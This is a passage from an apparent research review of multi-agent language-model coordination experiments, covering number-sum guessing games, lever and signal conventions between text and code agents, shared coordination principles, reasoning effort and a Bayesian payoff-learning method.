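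Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted whether a group would succeed, but groups with high levels of both did better (p = 0.014). This fits the game, since players have to follow the same feedback without all making the same move. Riedl measured both over the first ten rounds, because groups that fail play longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23% of groups had finished by then, so Riedl adjusted statistically for their absence. The third prompt's effect on performance through increased synergy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

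### Results with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The table shows how many groups succeeded, and how many had players with significantly different habits.

| Model | Solved: plain | Solved: personas | Solved: personas and thinking about others | Groups with different habits, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
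| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Personas helped Gemini by 15 points and Qwen3 by 20. With about 100 groups for each figure, differences of this size are unlikely to be chance. Adding an instruction to think about others did not reliably help, and three of the four models did slightly or substantially worse than with personas alone.

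To reach the hidden total, players' habits have to differ in a way that cancels the group's error. Llama 3.1 8B players had different habits in most groups, but the groups usually swung between too high and too low until the game ended.

Qwen3 failed differently, sometimes reasoning in circles without ever giving a guess. For example, it would write that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, that guesses had to be whole numbers, and that it should read the instructions again. The feedback was about the group's sum, so changes in the other players' guesses could explain the apparent contradiction. In some cases its reasoning included this explanation, but it could not settle on what the others would do next.

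Riedl reports that it helped to instruct Qwen3 in its prompt to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once. Maini and colleagues trained their model to do something similar. Only Qwen3 had an instruction that encouraged it to keep the same guess, so its success rates are hard to compare with the other models'.

Riedl did not test people. The results can't be compared directly with those from Roberts and Goldstone's large groups, whose players knew the group size.

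### Letting players see one another's guesses

In the standard game, players can't see each other's guesses. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested the effect of letting players see some or all of them. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played for 20 rounds with a target between 0 and 500. All players learned whether the sum was too high or too low. After the first round, the researchers added between 0 and 90 links, each of which let one player see another's past guesses, so with 90 links every player could see the past guesses of all the others.

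Groups with more links guessed closer to the target on average. Ilami and Heydari's score adds up a group's errors, giving later rounds less weight. In points, this works out to an average error of about 67 with no links and 44 with all 90, so even the best-informed groups were still far from the target. The trend across the seven link counts tested was significant (p = 0.001), though each count had only 12 runs.

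Who could see whom made no significant difference. The average error ranged from about 52 to 59 across four arrangements of 40 links, including one with a few highly connected players and one with two nearly separate clusters (p = 0.79). Showing more of the guesses early or late in the game had no clear effect either.

Players tended to copy the guesses they saw. When visible players had guessed one point higher on average, a player's next move was about 0.49 points higher. For players they could not see, the difference was 0.14 points.

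Copying could help groups get close to the target, even though players must guess differently to hit most targets exactly. Ilami and Heydari score groups by how close they get, and ten identical guesses can come within 5 of any target from 0 to 500. Their groups' average error was 44, so the main problem was finding roughly the right level. Maini and colleagues' groups had to hit the target exactly, so copying could have left them stuck a few points away.

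The links may also have helped more directly, by letting players work out the previous sum. The prompt did not say how many players there were, but a player who could see all nine others could count them and calculate the total. The study does not separate this benefit from the effect of copying.

### Newer models

Models much stronger than those tested here have since appeared, but apparently no one has published results for them in the number-sum game. The success rates above are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

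The closest evidence comes from a different game. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) tested seven models in September 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each agent decided whether to take part, and the group did best if one third of its members did. The group's loss was 1/9 if nobody took part and 4/9 if everybody did.

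Some agents received a private number. When they could reason first, GPT-6 Sol and both Gemini models took part 88% to 94% of the time if their number was in the lowest third of its range, and 0% to 9% of the time otherwise. This is a good solution because it lets identical agents act differently without any discussion.

Without private numbers, the two Gemini models stayed out in all 896 answers, and the Claude models stayed out in all 320 answers when they reasoned first. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning often included the argument that identical agents with identical prompts would all make the same choice, so it was better for nobody to take part than for everybody to. The models could have done better by choosing at random. If ten agents each took part with probability 1/3, their average loss, measured as the squared distance between the share taking part and one third, would be about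 0.02, compared with 0.11 if nobody took part.

The researchers describe this test as exploratory, and its agents made a single decision instead of adjusting over many rounds. But the number-sum game also requires identical players to make different choices. The letters in Maini and colleagues' prompts could serve the same purpose as the private numbers, if newer models used them that way.

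## Language-model pairs in repeated lever and signal games

In the number-sum game, copies of a model fail when they all make the same adjustment. Hayler and colleagues study pairs of players who must choose the same lever or give a signal the same meaning. The players have ten rounds to work out how from the results.

Two kinds of agent played the games. With a text agent, the model receives the rules, its role and everything it has observed so far before each move, then outputs an action. With a code agent, the model receives only the rules and writes a Python program for each of the two roles, and the programs play the game. The programs have a memory, so they can learn during a game, but only in ways the model wrote into them.

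In self-play, text agents are two copies of one model, while code agents are two programs from the same answer. In cross-play, the programs come from separate answers, written by the same model or by different ones. The prompts told the models to expect an independent partner and aim to coordinate well with it. Because of the cost, Hayler and colleagues paired text agents from different models only in other games, so all text-agent scores for the repeated games below come from self-play.

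### Giving a shape a meaning

In each round of Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice sees whether the blue or the red lever is correct. She can show Bob a square or a circle with no penalty, or reveal the correct lever for a 5-point penalty. Bob earns 10 points for choosing the right lever, loses 10 for the wrong one, or gets 0.5 for passing. He then learns which lever was correct. Always revealing the lever scores a safe 50, and signalling perfectly from the start scores 100.

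Players who share no code can still score 90.5 if Bob passes in round 1 and learns from the result what Alice's shape meant. Compared with revealing the lever, this earns 4.5 fewer points in round 1 and 5 more in every later round.

The table shows how text agents did in self-play, with 50 games per score. A game counts as failed if it scored 49.5 or less in the signal games, or 0 in Permuted Levers.

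| Game | GPT-5.2 | Failed games | Grok 4.1 Fast | Failed games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Hoc Conventions (out of 100) | 82.71 | 16% | 95.80 | 4% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals (out of 100) | 76.95 | 14% | 82.01 | 8% |
| Permuted Levers (out of 10) | 7.24 | 2% | 6.08 | 2% |

Both models scored far above the safe total in the signal games. Grok's 95.80 is more than players can expect if they have to learn the code during the game, so its copies must often have started with the same code. Suppose Bob guesses in round 1 and the pair makes no mistakes after that. The pair scores 100 if their codes match at the start and 80 if they don't, so an average of 95.80 would require a match in 79% of games. Starting with the same code helps two copies of Grok, but this tendency may not help Grok play with a different model.

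### A successful game and a failed one

In the harder version, Alice presses a button labelled "apple" or "banana", and Bob sees a square or a circle. A given button always produces the same shape during the game, but neither player knows which shape. Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button, so they can't agree on a code by matching the names of shapes and levers.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote a pair of programs that solve this. Alice always presses apple for blue and banana for red. Bob passes in round 1 and learns from the result. Suppose the banana button produces a square.

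| Round | Correct lever | Alice presses | Bob sees | Bob's choice | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Banana | Square | Passes, then learns that square means red | 0.5 |
| 2 | Blue | Apple | Circle | Pulls blue | 10 |
| 3 | Red | Banana | Square | Pulls red | 10 |

They continue in the same way and score 90.5, which is exactly what Gemini's programs averaged in self-play.

Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote programs in which Alice's code stays fixed and Bob learns it, but they reserve the first two rounds for this learning. Alice presses apple in round 1 and banana in round 2, regardless of which levers are correct, while Bob passes and notes the shapes. From round 3 on, apple means blue and banana means red, as in Gemini's programs. Gemini's Alice can also be paired with Grok's Bob.

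| Round | Correct lever | Alice presses | Bob sees | Bob's choice | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Banana | Square | Passes and records square as apple | 0.5 |
| 2 | Blue | Apple | Circle | Passes and records circle as banana | 0.5 |
| 3 | Red | Banana | Square | Reads apple and pulls blue | −10 |

Bob has the two shapes reversed, so he loses 10 points in every remaining round and the pair finishes with −79. The two programs differ only on what Alice does in the first two rounds. Bob could correct the mistake after round 3 by swapping the shapes, but Grok's strategy as described includes no learning after round 2.

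### Meeting at the same lever

In Permuted Levers, each player sees the five levers under a private numbering that stays fixed for all ten rounds. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 points and Grok averaged 6.08, both well below the best possible scores of 8.67 for players without roles and 9.2 for a leader and a follower.

One code agent, Claude Opus 4.5, recognised that if both players move to the other's lever after a miss, they will swap places and miss again. It therefore wrote a program with a rule to decide who moves. Each player starts with the lever they see as number 1. After a miss, a player moves to the partner's lever if it has a higher number than their own, and otherwise stays.

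Every other lever has a higher number than 1, so after a first miss both players move and swap places. Each now sees the partner on lever 1, which is lower than their own, so both stay there for the rest of the game. The pair scores 10 if they match in round 1 and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. Claude's programs averaged 2.27 in self-play and scored nothing in 79% of games.

The same rule works well with a different partner. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that always copies the partner's last lever after a miss. When it plays with Claude's program, the two swap levers in round 2. In round 3, Claude's program keeps its lever and DeepSeek's switches to match it. They match from then on, so they average ⅕ × 10 + ⅘ × 8 = 8.4. Two copies of DeepSeek's rule would keep swapping levers forever.

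### Why written policies fail with other partners

The next table shows code-agent scores averaged over five models: the four whose programs appear above, and GPT-5.2.

| Game | Both programs from one answer | Separate answers, same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 |
| Permuted Levers | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 |

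In ordinary Ad-Hoc Conventions, the programs were almost perfect in self-play, but pairs from different models averaged only half the safe total. Many programs used a fixed signaling code based on the labels. Grok matched the shapes and levers in the order in which the prompt listed them, so a square meant blue and a circle meant red. Gemini put both in alphabetical order, so a circle meant blue and a square meant red. Separately written Grok programs scored 100 with one another, and so did Gemini's. But when Grok's program plays with Gemini's, Bob chooses the wrong lever every time, and the pair scores −100 because neither program uses the results to revise its signaling code.

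DeepSeek's Alice uses a different kind of code. It reveals the lever in round 1, then shows a square if the correct lever is the same as in the previous round and a circle if it has changed. Grok's Bob takes a square to mean blue, so it interprets the signal correctly only when the previous lever was blue. This happens half the time, giving the pair an expected score of 5.

Using a fixed code with an unfamiliar partner is risky. If the partner shares the code with probability p, the expected score is 100p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds the 50 points from the safe option only when p is above 0.75. Self-play doesn't reveal this risk, because the model writes both programs together and gives them the same code. GPT-5.2's programs had the lowest self-play average of the five models, 83.33, but the highest average with other models' programs, 62.20. This is probably because some of them took the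 safe option.

Scrambling the signals made the game harder but doubled the average score between different models, probably because a code based on the names of the shapes no longer works, so more programs have to learn from the results. In Permuted Levers, programs did better with a separately written partner than in self-play. Two copies of a rule often move at the same time, but with two different rules, one player may move while the other stays.

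### Shared written principles

Designers who use Other-Play agree on a training rule before they know which games their agents will play. Hayler and colleagues propose a similar agreement for language models, based on what they call a coordination-friendly definition. This is a short text of general principles that independent developers would all include in their agents' prompts.

Their handwritten version tells the agent to avoid any action or policy that relies on an arbitrary convention. It suggests checking whether a different but equivalent signalling code could replace the current one, and whether the players could swap their assigned roles.

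These principles worked well in Cat & Dog, the one-round game in which Alice can give up points to show Bob the animal. Text agents from different models often chose conflicting codes for the light without the principles, but every pair tested with them took the safe option of showing the animal and scored 5.

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the principles stopped text agents from forming a convention. GPT-5.2 and Grok both scored exactly 50 in self-play, down from 82.71 and 95.80. With scrambled signals, they scored 49.91 and 49.64. They failed because the checks reject arbitrary signals, and Alice's first signal is always arbitrary, since she could equally well have used the other shape. The checks don't distinguish between a code the partner must already know and one the partner can learn, so they reject the signal even though Bob could learn its meaning from the result.

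The principles eliminated GPT-5.2's failed games in ordinary Ad-Hoc Conventions but lowered its score by 33 points per game. Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution better than relying on fragile codes. That preference is reasonable when a partner probably has a fixed code of its own, but with a partner who can learn, the caution wastes most of the ten rounds.

Code agents benefited less from the principles. With them, the average score for programs from different models rose from 25.49 to 36.23 in ordinary Ad-Hoc Conventions but fell from 51.21 to 43.73 with scrambled signals. Both scores with the principles are below the 50 that the programs would earn by always revealing the lever. Hayler and colleagues found that models changed their programs in response to the principles but rarely covered unusual cases.

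The researchers also had a program search for better principles. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to the text, and the search favoured versions that raised the cross-play scores of separately written Grok policies in Cat & Dog and a game about crossing a fragile bridge. The resulting one-sentence principle is to choose actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. The principle improved Grok's overall self-play score as a text agent more than the handwritten principles did. Code agents from different models improved modestly.

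Examples were less reliable than principles as guidance for the models. In one test, the prompt described successful play in Ad-Hoc Conventions and two other games before the models played Cat & Dog. Across 16 pairings of four models, including each model with itself, the examples raised the average score from 3.3 to 4.3. The handwritten principles raised it to 5.0. With only five games per pairing, the improvement from examples could be due to chance.

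Developers could also train a model to form conventions during a conversation. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) tested this in repeated reference games, in which one player describes an item and the other has to pick it out. People usually settle on short names for items that come up again. Models without the extra training often wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept introducing new words. Models with the training wrote shorter, more consistent messages and became more accurate over time. People still shortened their messages more than any model, to an average of 17.3 characters. The handwritten principles in Ad-Hoc Conventions suppress this skill of forming conventions. However, describing a picture or an object is easier than giving meaning to an arbitrary shape, because both players already know what the words mean.

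### More reasoning and newer models

In Cat & Dog, the only game where Hayler and colleagues tested the effect of more reasoning, it did not consistently help. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort rose from low to medium to high, its score fell from 3.23 to 0.97 to 0.86. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at the same levels, differences small enough to be due to chance. When these models reasoned for longer, their reasoning more often included the false assumption that they and their partner already shared a convention.

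Newer models did the opposite. The table shows how often each one, playing Alice, chose to reveal the animal.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More effort made a large difference for Claude Opus 5 but little for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also did much worse than the older GPT-5.2, which had revealed the animal about 75% of the time. The small model Qwen3-14B consistently played the safe strategy, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not.

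Models also misjudged how well they could predict copies of themselves. When GPT-5.2 was told in the prompt that its partner was an identical copy, it revealed the animal only about 5% of the time. Instead, it turned on the light for both cats and dogs, so Bob could not use the light to tell which animal it had seen.

These results may not carry over to the repeated games. Revealing is the best choice for strangers in a single round of Cat & Dog, but a pair that always reveals in Ad-Hoc Conventions gives up about 40 points. A model that becomes more cautious with more reasoning could therefore do better in Cat & Dog and worse in Ad-Hoc Conventions.

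Aharon and colleagues also found no clear benefit from more reasoning when models tried to choose the same answer to a question. GPT-oss-120B sometimes did worse with more effort. It wrote increasingly elaborate explanations but often chose the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Models from the same family matched each other much more often than mixed groups, which is another reason not to treat self-play scores as evidence about unfamiliar partners.

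### Learning the payoffs from noisy results

Hayler and colleagues tell their players the exact payoff of each outcome. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that have to learn the payoffs during play. The players in these games do not share a common payoff. In one game, both want to choose the same action but each prefers a different one, and another is the prisoner's dilemma. The study therefore concerns learning incentives in repeated games more generally, rather than finding a shared target.

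After each round, both players see both actions. Each player also privately receives a payoff

r = u(a) + noise,

where a is the pair of actions and u(a) is that player's true average payoff for it. The player has a list of possible payoff tables and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule.

In the experiment, the list allows each entry to differ from its true value by up to two standard deviations of the noise, in steps of half a standard deviation. After about 40 observations of one pair of actions, the true value is typically about 150 times as probable as the nearest wrong value, if the two started out equally probable. The player learns nothing about pairs of actions that never occur.

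Kang's method, posterior-sampling best response, has three steps:

1. Choose a possible strategy for the partner at random, according to its current probability.
2. Choose a possible payoff table in the same way.
3. Play the strategy that would do best if both were correct.

Kang proves that agents using this method eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

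- Each agent's list of strategies includes the one its partner is really using, and its list of payoff tables includes the true one.
- The agent knows how the noise is distributed.
- The evidence eventually rules out all the wrong strategies and payoff tables that would change the agent's decisions.
- The agents carry out the plans they choose.
- The game is not of a certain adversarial type, in which learning and playing well can conflict. Two-player common-payoff games are never of this type, because the partner's best reply is also the best one for the agent.

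Let α be the probability an agent gives to strategies that would mislead it, and δ the probability it gives to misleading payoff tables. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the payoff of the agent's chosen plan is at most 2α + 4δ below that of the best reply to its beliefs about the partner. For example, when α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.14.

The first assumption is hard to meet with a stranger, who may use a strategy that is not on the list. The theorem also doesn't specify how long learning takes or which equilibrium the players reach. Like Young's guarantee for trial-and-error learning, it therefore does not rule out two players settling on a wrong lever.

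Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model, in games of at least 200 rounds. In the prompt, Kang described a cooperative pattern for each game and said that the partner was likely to follow it. The table shows how often the players followed this pattern in rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 games. "Direct choice" means that the model only named an action, and "predict, then act" means that it first predicted its partner's next move.

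| Game | Direct choice | Predict, then act | Kang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with different preferences | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Taking turns to offer discounts | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helping someone who may stop working | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Selling goods of uncertain quality | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

When the players knew the payoffs, Kang's method followed the pattern at least 99.5% of the time in every game. Cooperation was less reliable when they had to learn the payoffs, but the method still did far better than the other two. Those methods usually reached some equilibrium, but often not the cooperative one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it is also an equilibrium for both players to betray each other in every round.

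The result is weaker evidence about a language model's own ability to learn payoffs. The model suggests which strategy its partner is using, but the method then simulates replies and selects the best one. The list of payoff tables was centred on the true values, and the prompt already described what the players should expect from each other. Since both players were copies of one model using the same method, the experiment does not show how well either would learn with an unfamiliar partner.
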